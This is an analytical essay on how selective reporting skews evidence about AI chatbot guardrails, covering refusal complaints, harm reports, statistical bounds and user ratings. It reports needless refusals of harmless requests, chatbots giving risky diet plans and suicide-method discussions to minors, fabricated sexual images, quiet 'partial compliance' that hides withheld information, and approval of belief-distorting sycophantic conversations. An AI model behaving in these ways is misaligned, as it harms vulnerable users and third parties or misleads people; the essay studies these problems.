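# Who Objects to AI Guardrails and Who Is Harmed Without Them: Selection Effects in the Evidence

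## Guardrails, their two kinds of error, and who can complain

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He conceded that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", and went on to announce looser rules. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reproduces much of the post.

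The restrictions Altman had in mind are guardrails. A guardrail is any measure that makes an AI system refuse, soften, redirect or block an output in order to prevent harm. Every company that offers a chatbot or an image generator to the public has to decide how strict its guardrails should be, and it bases that decision partly on ratings, complaints, the verdicts of paid judges and reports of things that went wrong. The people who provide this feedback are not a representative sample of the people whom guardrails affect. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect, meaning that the observed cases differ systematically from the unobserved ones.

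### The promise of October 2025

Altman made two promises in his post. OpenAI would relax the restrictions "in most cases" because, by his account, it had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and had new tools. From around December, it would also allow erotica for age-verified adults, under a principle he called "treat adult users like adults". The second promise drew most of the attention, more than Altman had expected. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* that Altman then described erotica as only one example of greater freedom for adults and said the mental-health safeguards would stay.

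OpenAI has not yet released the erotica feature, which it postponed from December to the first quarter of 2026. Near the end of that quarter, a spokesperson said that other work mattered more to more users, though the company still believed in the principle (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*). In late March, OpenAI put the project on hold indefinitely. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted long-term research into sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before it decided anything. The press has reported no new date. In September, the Brazilian newspaper report *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) found the old restrictions still in force. OpenAI has since become stricter on some other subjects.

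The objections that preceded the March decision came from employees, investors and advisers. Some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the plan, worried that users would form unhealthy attachments. As far as the reporting shows, nobody in these groups said that such a chatbot had harmed them. They objected on behalf of hypothetical users or the company. OpenAI gave a shortage of hard data on the effects as one reason to wait, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

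Whether OpenAI was right to promise the change, or right to shelve it, depends on how many people lost something through the restrictions, how many the restrictions protected, and how badly those people would have fared otherwise. Neither announcement gave these figures, and Altman's remark about "many users" concerns only the first. A company can get some idea of that number from the complaints it receives, but it is less clear how it could find the other two.

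### What guardrails do

The most familiar guardrail is the refusal, in which the system declines all or part of a request. Most refusals come from training. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good and bad answers, or on grades that people and other models give its answers, until it tends to decline certain kinds of request. This tendency is stored in the same millions or billions of numerical settings as everything else the model has learned, so a developer cannot simply delete it for one subject. For example, The Next Web reports that OpenAI's engineers, working on the adult mode, had trouble getting models trained to avoid sexual content to produce it reliably, and that models trained on data containing sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

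A guardrail can also make an answer less detailed instead of withholding it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give every user less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even where the detail is available elsewhere online. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will still discuss how an attack affected a community or what the warning signs were, but will not reconstruct the attack.

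A filter is a program separate from the main model, often a smaller model trained to classify text or images, that checks requests or outputs and blocks any it scores as too dangerous. Some measures act on the whole conversation. Under the October rules, ChatGPT can end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account after several such endings. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (2026) describes interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct the user to help.

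Routing is harder to notice. The service passes a conversation, or a single message, to a different model that the developer considers safer for the purpose, and the user may notice only a change of tone. In 2025 some users told Nolan they worried that OpenAI was moving them to a newer model "without consent or notification".

Age limits apply several of these measures together to a group of people. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals that include the account's age, the hours its owner is active and the owner's stated age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists what users judged to be under 18 see less of, including graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual or romantic role play. When the estimate is uncertain, the account gets the stricter treatment. Since August 2026 these users have had their own version of ChatGPT.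 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes it as a default that neither teenagers nor parents have to switch on.

### Two ways to be wrong

A guardrail can be too strict or too loose. An over-refusal occurs when the system refuses a request it could have answered without undue risk. Softening and rerouting can also be too strict, though the user loses less. A permissive output is an answer or image that a stricter guardrail would have stopped or changed. Most permissive outputs do no harm, and a guardrail strict enough to prevent all of them would make the product useless. They are errors only when they hurt someone badly enough to outweigh the looser rule's benefits to everyone else.

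People disagree about which refusals are "undue". A historian who asks which weapons an attacker used and how he got them poses no danger, and to the historian a refusal is plainly a mistake. But the system has mainly the text of the request to go on, and a person planning an attack could type the same words. OpenAI chose to ignore motive on this subject, writing that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Whether that counts as over-refusal can't be settled by one asker's innocence, because it depends on how many askers of each kind there are and what the rare dangerous one gains from the answer.

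Age prediction can make both kinds of error, taking an adult for a minor or a minor for an adult. The Next Web reports an overall error rate of about 10 per cent in OpenAI's internal tests. The Decoder reports that the system took about 12 per cent of minors for adults, and puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. If that rate held across all of them, about 12 million minors a week would have had the adult version. Both error rates date from March 2026, and OpenAI has since said that it strengthened the system.

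An adult wrongly treated as a child finds out when ChatGPT declines a request it used to grant. OpenAI expected this and lets the adult correct the error by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. The adult's complaint is correct, and its loudness is no reason to discount it. A 15-year-old wrongly treated as an adult has nothing to complain about, because no access has been lost and reporting the error would only take it away.

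OpenAI's rule of sending uncertain accounts to the stricter version therefore lets fewer minors through but catches more adults, so complaints should rise. They would rise just as much whether the rule had prevented a great deal of harm or hardly any.

### Who is missing from the complaints

The same imbalance applies to guardrails in general. A person who is refused notices immediately, wanted the answer, and knows which company to blame. A permissive output looks like good service at first. Any harm may occur weeks later and somewhere else, and the person harmed may never report it, for several reasons.

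Some people harmed by a chatbot's answer don't connect the harm to the answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to come off a prescribed drug, follows the schedule it confidently gives him, and falls ill again two months later. He may well blame the relapse on the illness rather than the schedule.

Others are content, such as a user who comes to depend on a chatbot for company, sees less of friends, and rates every conversation highly. The users who protested in 2025 at losing GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, included people who mourned friendships and romances with it. Their satisfaction was real, but they could have been satisfied whether the attachment was doing them good or harm, so their satisfaction doesn't show which it was doing.

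A person in crisis is in no state to file a report. As a partial substitute, OpenAI built an alert for parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on such an account and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, but no alert went out. This staged conversation is weak evidence of how often real alerts fail, but it shows how a failure could go unnoticed, because a parent who receives no alert cannot tell whether the system missed a warning or there was nothing to report.

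Children have their own reasons not to complain. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (ABC News, 2026) describes research from 2025 in which investigators posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them against the risky behaviour they asked about, then gave them a detailed, personalised plan for it, in some cases a severely restricted diet. A real child who asked for that diet would have received what she wanted, and to report it she would have had to tell an adult what she was doing.

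When a user dies, someone else has to find the conversation and report the harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over the deaths of users, according to The Next Web. A death enters the record this way only if relatives can get into the user's account, suspect that the conversations mattered, and are willing to go to court.

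A third party is someone affected by an AI output they did not request. AFP notes that people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to fabricate sexual images of real people, including children. The user who requested such an image has no reason to complain about getting it, while the person depicted does but may not know that the image exists or which program made it, and has no rating button to press. The limits on violence and child abuse material exist largely to protect third parties, who will seldom learn that a refusal spared them harm.

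Even so, not everyone who meets a refusal complains. Under the October 2026 rules, a teenager who asks how the family's burglar alarm works, because someone broke in last week, may get no practical answer and will probably try another website. An adult whom the age predictor has wrongly classed as a minor may not realise it. OpenAI tells users they can check their settings to see whether it has added safeguards to their account, but few people would think to look. A softened answer also has nothing to show where material was left out. Refusals are generally easier to notice than harms from permissive outputs, but a user can notice a refusal, lose something important because of it, and still not complain.

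A developer or regulator can draw on several sources to learn which way a guardrail errs. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, choose between pairs of answers, complain on forums and sign petitions. Developers pay raters, consult clinicians and publish some of their own tests. OpenAI now publishes tests for under-18s in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and has promised a first report on preventing violence for early 2027. Outside groups pose as users, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Incident databases collect cases from the press, and the OECD's database even has an entry for the adult mode that was never released, *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026). Courts receive lawsuits, and some laws oblige companies to report. Developers can search their own records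 of conversations for signs of risk, while researchers can survey victims or study health records. Each source has its own reporting rate, the share of affected people whose cases reach it, and that rate may be very different for people frustrated by a refusal than for people hurt by an answer.

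## How selective reporting distorts estimates of harm

The number of reports a company can expect from any group is the product of three quantities:

expected reports = size of the group × share affected × reporting rate

The company can count its users and its reports, but it can't work out the share of users affected without knowing what fraction of affected users report.

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users. Refusals annoy 5 per cent of users, and 2 per cent of those annoyed complain. Permissive outputs harm 0.1 per cent of users, and 0.5 per cent of those harmed report it.

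| | Annoyed by refusals | Harmed by permissive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 5% | 0.1% |
| People affected | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected reports | 1,000 | 5 |

Complaints about refusals outnumber reports of harm by 200 to 1, while annoyed people outnumber harmed people by only 50 to 1, because annoyed people are four times as likely to report. Neither ratio accounts for severity. If the average harm were a hundred times as bad as the average annoyance, permissive outputs would be doing twice as much damage as refusals, but complaints about refusals would still make up 99.5 per cent of the messages the company receives.

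The distortion can also run the other way. If the harm were of a kind that lawyers and journalists look for, and 20 per cent of victims came forward, the company would receive 200 reports of harm. The ratio of reports would then be 5 to 1, making refusals look like a much smaller part of the problem than they are.

### What goes into a reporting rate

City governments have the same difficulty with reports of potholes and fallen trees. A neighbourhood that sends in few reports may have few problems, or its residents may seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that a simple count of reports can't distinguish the two. They used duplicate reports instead, because once one person has reported a fallen tree, the speed at which others report the same tree shows how readily people in that area report.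 Harm in chatbot conversations produces few duplicate reports, because a private conversation usually has only one witness. Other ways to estimate a reporting rate, such as comparing overlapping lists of cases (capture–recapture), need sources that could each have reached the same people.

The reporting rate is itself a product of several rates, so biases in them multiply. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the filters between a harm and a public database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. A record has to survive and reach a person who will report it. The database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fall within its scope. If each of these six filters let through 40 per cent of cases (again an invented figure), about 0.4 per cent would reach the database. A refusal passes the first two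 almost automatically. With the other four unchanged, about 2.6 per cent of refusals would reach the database, roughly six times the share of harms, even if people were equally willing to report both.

The share of harms that gets reported probably changes over time, so a doubling of reports may not mean a doubling of harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and the media, gains entries when AI attracts more public attention. It may gain fewer as AI becomes routine and individual failures stop being news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for this by dividing incidents by estimates of use, allowing for the delay between an event and its report, and using Google search volumes as a measure of attention. This should give a better estimate of the trend,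 but the total amount of harm remains unknown. Because searches also rise when harm increases, the correction may remove part of a real increase.

### Missing at random, and not at random

Data are missing at random when the process that hides an outcome is independent of the outcome. A weaker version, which Molinari states formally in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), requires this only among people who share some known characteristic. Data are missing not at random when the chance that an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself, even among people who share that characteristic. Suppose that users rate one in ten answers about cooking and one in a hundred about divorce. The ratings are missing at random given the subject if pleased and displeased users are equally likely to rate within each subject, and missing not at random if displeased users rate more often.

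Inverse probability weighting is the standard correction for the milder problem. The analyst estimates each person's chance of appearing in the data, then weights each person who does appear by one divided by that chance. If a cooking rating had a 10% chance of appearing and a divorce rating had a 1% chance, the first would count as ten people and the second as a hundred.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this repair on simulated chatbot feedback. They used answers that GPT-4 had already scored and counted those with at least 7 out of 10 as good, which was about 62 per cent of them. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on some of the answers. When only the subject affected who clicked, weighting by subject gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share of good answers.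 In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied users on the same subject. The estimated share of good answers was then 26 per cent without weighting and 38 per cent with it, which was still about 25 points too low.

For each subject, the company observes how many people clicked and how many of the clicks were positive. But there are three unknowns: the share of good answers, and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users click. Infinitely many combinations therefore fit the data. To narrow them down, Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that roughly 7 per cent of satisfied users click, and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. Their estimate of the share of good answers rose to 55 per cent, with a range of 38 to 72 per cent that contained the true value. However, 7 per cent was also the average rate they had built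 into their simulation for satisfied users. The test shows how valuable good outside knowledge of reporting behaviour would be, but a real company may not have it.

Companies can also infer satisfaction from what users do, such as whether they copy an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people copy good factual answers but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, even if they liked it. A company that took not copying as a sign of dislike would underestimate how much users liked those conversations.

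Weighting also requires everyone to have some chance of appearing in the data, because there is no record to weight for someone who could never appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, includes no child's own account. Every case came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. Giving those cases more weight increases the estimated number of children whose cases somebody took up, but it cannot add children who told nobody.

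When victims are very unlikely to report harm, a company can estimate the total hardly better than if they could not report at all. Suppose that a product harms 1,000 people a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it. In about 99 years out of 100, the company receives no reports and estimates that nobody was harmed. In the remaining year, it receives one report, which it weights by 100,000 to correct for underreporting, and estimates 100,000 victims. The estimates average about 1,000 over the long run, but each year's estimate is badly wrong.

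### Bounds instead of estimates

Since 1989 the economist Charles Manski has argued for reporting the whole range of answers that the data allow. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method, which starts from an identity:

P(harm) = P(harm | seen) × P(seen) + P(harm | unseen) × P(unseen)

Here P(harm) is the share of all people harmed, and P(harm | seen) is the share harmed among those whose outcome the analyst observes. The data supply every term except P(harm | unseen), which could be anything from zero to one. Setting it to zero gives the lowest possible value of P(harm) and setting it to one gives the highest, so the gap between them equals the unseen share of the population.

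Suppose a company surveys 1,000 users, 100 reply, and 10 of those describe a harm. Between 1 and 91 per cent of the 1,000 were harmed, depending on how many of the 900 who didn't reply were harmed. The range would be the same if the company surveyed a million users and the same proportions replied and described a harm. A larger sample reduces random error, but it also includes more people who don't reply.

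For the five reports in the invented example, the pure bound is useless, since anywhere from five people to all million users could have been harmed. If we assume that between 0.1 and 10 per cent of harmed people report, the range narrows to between 50 people (5 ÷ 0.1) and 5,000 (5 ÷ 0.001). The estimate still varies a hundredfold because the assumed reporting rate does. Chance widens the range a little more, because a group that averages five reports a year will quite often send three or eight.

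Comparisons of how many people are annoyed by guardrails and how many are harmed without them are uncertain because both numbers are uncertain. If between 1 and 10 per cent of annoyed users complain, 1,000 complaints would mean 10,000 to 100,000 annoyed users. If between 50 and 5,000 people are harmed, the ratio of annoyed to harmed people could be as low as 2 to 1 or as high as 2,000 to 1.

### What it costs to narrow the range

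Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but make them less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Manski and Molinari (2020) illustrate this with real data in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about half of one per cent of its population, and 19.5 per cent of those tested were positive. With no assumption about untested people, the range for the state's infection rate was at least 99.5 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was plausible because testing sites mostly required symptoms or contact with a known case. This narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 51.7 per cent. Adding an expert's guess that a quarter to a half of infections caused no symptoms raised the lower limit to 0.2 per cent but did not change the upper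 limit.

In Illinois, most coronavirus tests came back negative, which put a ceiling on the infection rate among tested people. Assuming that untested people were infected at no higher a rate extended that ceiling to everyone else. A similar assumption doesn't help a company that counts incident reports. Everyone who files a report alleges harm, so assuming that silent users fared no worse rules out nothing. Thumbs ratings are more useful because they come from both pleased and displeased users. If displeased users are more likely to click, the displeased share of clicks is a ceiling on the displeased share of users. In Morandi and Viswanathan's main simulation, that ceiling was 74 per cent and the true figure was about 38 per cent.

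A company could instead assume a limit on how selective the reporting is. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) does this for the coronavirus data, and its upper bound changes as the limit on selectivity tightens. For guardrails, the limit would apply to how many times more likely annoyed users are to complain than harmed people are to report. If that factor is between 1 and 20, the observed ratio of 200 to 1 corresponds to a true ratio between 200 to 1 and 10 to 1. The company doesn't need to know either reporting rate, but it must defend the figure of 20. The factor could be in the thousands for a harm that victims don't recognise.

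Combining groups can also narrow the range of possible estimates. Manski imagines three doctors whose patients' survival rates, on the data alone, lie in the ranges 40–70, 20–60 and 50–100 per cent. If all three have patients with the same prospects, the survival rate must fall within all three ranges, and so between 50 and 60 per cent. A chatbot company could do the same with three countries that have different complaint systems, but it would have to assume that its product does equal harm in each.

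The strongest assumption is that the data are missing at random. It reduces the range to a single number, which is exactly 10 per cent in the survey of 1,000 users. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

A wide range can still settle a decision, although some statisticians think such ranges are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that William Cochran, who had helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, had come to share that view by 1977. One rule that Manski recommends, minimax regret, selects the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose a looser guardrail would cause between 50 and 5,000 harms, and its benefits to other users are worth as much as avoiding 1,000 harms. Loosening could turn out 4,000 harms worse than keeping the guardrail, while keeping it could turn out at most 950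 worse than loosening, so the rule selects keeping it. If the benefits were worth 3,000 harms, the worst cases would be 2,000 for loosening and 2,950 for keeping, so the rule would select loosening. Both results depend on the upper limit of 5,000, which assumes that at least one harmed person in a thousand reports.

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases, with a range that widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. They leave the calculation to future work.

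### When people approve of what harmed them

Some harmed users appear in the data as satisfied customers, a case the discussion so far has left out. Of the 1,000 harmed users in the invented example, suppose that 900 liked the answer that harmed them and that one in ten of those clicked thumbs-up. The company then has 90 approving ratings and five reports of harm from the same group. Inverse probability weighting would make matters worse by counting the 90 ratings as 900 satisfied users. Even with no missing data, ratings from all 1,000 users would favour the outputs by 900 to 100.

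Morandi and Viswanathan's correction cannot help here, because they assume that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are always right and that selection affects only whether users leave one. Faulty medical tests are a closer parallel. Manski and Molinari allowed for 10 to 40 per cent of negative coronavirus tests being wrong. In Illinois, negative tests that might have been false contributed about 32 points of the 51.7 per cent ceiling, and positive tests contributed the other 19.5. An analyst of chatbot ratings could make a similar allowance. If 95 per cent of users approve of an answer, and it has harmed up to 2 per cent of those users, the ceiling on harm rises by 1.9 points. But the 2 per cent must come from outside the ratings, perhaps from a follow-up of users' health or from experiments on how often people approve of harmful answers.

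Under an outside standard, someone other than the user decides what counts as harm. A woman who says a chatbot companion has done her good may be right even if an expert disagrees. Users can also mistake a helpful refusal for a harmful one, or the reverse. A user whom a refusal kept from a dangerous diet may complain bitterly, and the company will count the complaint as evidence of over-refusal. Another may thank the chatbot for cautiously telling her to see a doctor some time, when the information it withheld would have led her to go to hospital that night.

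### Who speaks up

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in a 1970 book that dissatisfied customers can either leave, which he called exit, or protest, which he called voice. Exit generally requires no sacrifice unless the customer feels some loyalty, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. In a 1974 essay revisiting the book, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) added that protest can become rewarding in itself, as the wave of American protest after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him. He also warned that apparent apathy often conceals considerable interest, because people who care may expect others to protest for them. And he predicted that customers would quietly leave a food company if its product tasted worse, but would speak up if it became a health hazard.

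In a 1975 consumer survey, Best and Andreasen (*Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*) found that people complained about roughly a third of the problems they noticed. Somewhat more than half of those complaints ended satisfactorily, and outside complaints bodies played a very small part. A household's status affected both whether it noticed problems and whether it acted on them. *Complaint as a Problem Solving Mechanism* (1978) objected that the interviewers came from an activist consumer group and that their probing magnified very minor defects. If so, people probably complained about more than a third of serious problems, because trivial ones inflated the total. The share of all problems that led to complaints was still lower than a third, since the survey could count only those that buyers had noticed.

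Leaving a free chatbot is usually easier than replacing a faulty toaster, because users can open a rival in another browser tab. Hirschman would therefore expect most people who meet a refusal to leave without complaining. The company may not even notice that they left, because, as Hirschman observed, when all suppliers are equally unsatisfactory, each gains unhappy customers as fast as it loses them. The users who protested at losing GPT-4o also fit the theory, since no rival offered the same companion and they would have lost a good deal by leaving. Users of a free product also have no refund to hope for when they complain, which suggests a reporting rate well below a third.

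However, complaining has become much easier. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) found that tweets to the major US airlines increased when service quality fell. Its model predicts more complaints in markets with few firms, which roughly describes the chatbot market. This is encouraging for evidence about refusals, because users notice a refusal just as passengers notice a late flight.

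Hirschman's theory is less encouraging for harms from permissive outputs. His prediction about health hazards works only if customers can see the hazard. His essay also discusses services that buyers cannot easily judge, such as medicine and day care, where neither exit nor voice is likely to protect them. Medical or emotional advice from a chatbot seems to belong in that category. The theory does not cover third parties, since they were never customers.

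### Complaints as a measure of intensity

Complaining takes effort, so complaint counts probably carry some information about how strongly people feel. A company that discounts them loses some of that information. Liu and colleagues found that New York residents reported hazardous street-tree problems at substantially higher rates than less hazardous ones. But for comparable problems, the reporting rate in downtown Manhattan was three times the rate in Queens, and rates rose with income and education. That gap is unlikely to reflect only how much the problems mattered to residents.

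The number of complaints is a fair guide to how strongly people object when the people compared all know about the problem, find it equally easy to complain, and expect about the same result from complaining. A company that tries two refusal rules on similar users in the same week comes close to meeting these conditions. If one rule draws three times as many complaints, it is very probably the more annoying. But the count measures only how many people were annoyed enough to complain, which may not be very annoyed if complaining takes one click. Organised campaigns make the count a weaker guide still, because the effort of complaining doesn't deter people who find protest rewarding.

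The argument fails when a company compares complaints about refusals with reports of harm. A man who blames his relapse on his illness won't complain about the dosing schedule a chatbot gave him, however ill he becomes. Severe harm can even be reported less often than mild harm, because users who have died can't report it and users in a psychiatric ward probably can't either.

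## Ratings and votes from users, and models trained on them

Rating an answer takes much less effort than writing a complaint. Most chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Developers use the results to compare versions of a model and sometimes to train the next one. Unlike a complaint, which changes a guardrail only if it persuades somebody at the company, a rating used in training can change the model without anyone having read the conversation.

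### Who presses the buttons

Users leave most answers unrated. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks' use of Cider Chat, Google's chat assistant for software developers. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 per cent of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a Love reaction, a heart that users add by holding a finger on the message.

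Some older systems had higher response rates. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a public research chatbot from Meta, where 31 per cent of users left at least one thumb rating. Asking directly also helps. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes an entry in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational programs. Amazon's system asked each user for a score from 1 to 5 at the end, and received a score in 43 per cent of conversations. Of the people who answered, 23 per cent gave a 1 or a 2. By Manski's method, the share of all conversations that deserved such a score is between 10 and 67 per cent. More extraverted users also gave higher scores, so the average partly reflects who used the system.

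In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) describe a survey of 526 ChatGPT users from May 2023. They looked for people who had given feedback, recruiting on forums and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, so the share who had used the thumbs buttons (76 per cent) can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users. Differences within the sample are more informative. Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write a comment, though both associations were fairly weak. Among the 78 people who had used none of the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing the features existed.

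A company that counts ratings instead of people gives heavy users still more weight, since they have more answers to rate. Heavy users probably meet more refusals than occasional users. They probably also include most of the people who depend on the chatbot, so it is unclear which way their extra weight shifts the total.

### What a thumb cannot express

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records one person's judgement of one answer or conversation, usually within minutes. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that nobody can rate an answer without first using the chatbot, which excludes third parties. Users also couldn't revise their ratings, so someone who followed a chatbot's advice and regretted it a month later couldn't take back a thumbs-up.

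In 2023, ChatGPT offered a text box for comments, with boxes to tick if an answer was harmful, untrue or unhelpful. OpenAI had said at launch that it wanted to hear about harmful outputs. But among the 152 people in the survey who had written comments, social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. Most wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the product, report a bug or suggest a feature.

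A thumbs-down on a refusal is also hard to interpret. The user may object to the rule, to the lecture that came with it, or to the model's misreading of the question. Each problem would need a different fix from the company, but the rating doesn't show which one the user meant.

### How voters judge refusals

Paired votes remove some of this vagueness because the voter compares two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single request. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier was 88 per cent accurate on answers he had held back.

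He separated ethical refusals, made on grounds of safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, made on the grounds that the model lacks the means to answer, such as access to today's gold price. He also tracked answers that opened with an ethical warning but still helped.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
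| Ethical warning, then help | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals often tied, probably because both models sometimes refused the same request. When the other model gave a normal answer, the refusal won 4% of the time. The gap remained after Pasch controlled for the competing models and the length of their answers. An ethical refusal then lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, so users evidently mind being told that a model is unwilling to help more than being told that it is unable to.

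The penalty was smaller for some kinds of request and some kinds of refusal. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text about violence, hate, crime and similar subjects. Ethical refusals won 11 per cent of match-ups when the tool had flagged the request and 7 per cent when it hadn't. They did best on requests that the tool classed as hateful or illicit, winning 15 to 17 per cent, and won at most 5 per cent on sexual or violent ones. Longer refusals did clearly better than short ones, and refusals that engaged with the substance of the request did slightly better than stock phrases.

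Some of this is good evidence of over-refusal. The moderation tool flagged nothing in 70 per cent of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, including requests for light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses subtle cases, so some of those refusals may have been right. But a voter who marks down a model for refusing to tell a joke is very likely right, and the developer should want to know.

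The votes are much weaker evidence of whether the benefits of refusing a dangerous request outweighed the drawbacks. Users vote as soon as both answers appear, before any harm has had time to occur, and third parties have no vote. The win rate therefore reflects everything the user loses from a refusal or gains from a permissive answer, but none of the harm. Even refusals of flagged requests lost about four times as often as they won. A developer who tuned a model purely to win these votes would remove nearly all its ethical refusals, whether or not they prevented harm.

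The voters also selected themselves by visiting a website to compare chatbots, and Pasch warns that they may not resemble users elsewhere. They chose the requests too, and some of them were probably testing the models' limits and didn't need the answer.

### Refusals that do not look like refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem by assigning 480 recruited participants both their requests and their motives. Each participant had eight exchanges with a chatbot, for a total of 3,840. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either as a humorist compiling a gift book or as someone hoping to turn the jokes against a group of people. The chatbot then gave a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a pointer to a safer topic, or what the researchers call partial compliance. In partial compliance, the chatbot sounds cooperative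 and gives general information, but it deliberately leaves out anything specific enough to act on and doesn't mention that it is declining.

Participants preferred the full answer whatever motive they were assigned. They rated flat refusals worst, and partial compliance displeased them less than half as much. How well the response matched a participant's expectations explained the largest share of the differences in ratings, while the assigned motive on its own explained almost none. Even participants' views of what was ethically appropriate depended mainly on how the chatbot had responded, so such ratings are a poor way to check where a rule should lie.

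Motive mattered in one comparison, where participants given a malicious role reacted more negatively to a refusal than those given an innocent role. If real users behave the same way, the angriest ratings will come disproportionately from people the system was right to refuse. But the evidence is thin. The participants were Americans playing a role in a single exchange, nobody could check that they stayed in it, and none of them had a personal stake in the answer.

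Users probably rate partial compliance well in part because, like any softened answer, it hides the guardrail. A partial answer helps someone who wanted only a general one. But a nurse who needed the exact dose may make do with a vague one, whereas a flat refusal would have sent her to a reference book. She is then worse off than if she had been refused, and less likely to complain. A company that chose its style of refusal by ratings would tend to shift the harm of over-refusal toward cases that ratings can't detect.

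### Approval of conversations that may mislead

The largest published analysis of real ratings comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used another model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for those that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that the neighbours are spying on him, declare a user's partner a narcissist, or write every message in a courtship for the user to send word for word. In ordinary use, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

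Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. In the smaller number where a distortion seemed to have actually happened, approval was still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had apparently acted or judged against their own values.

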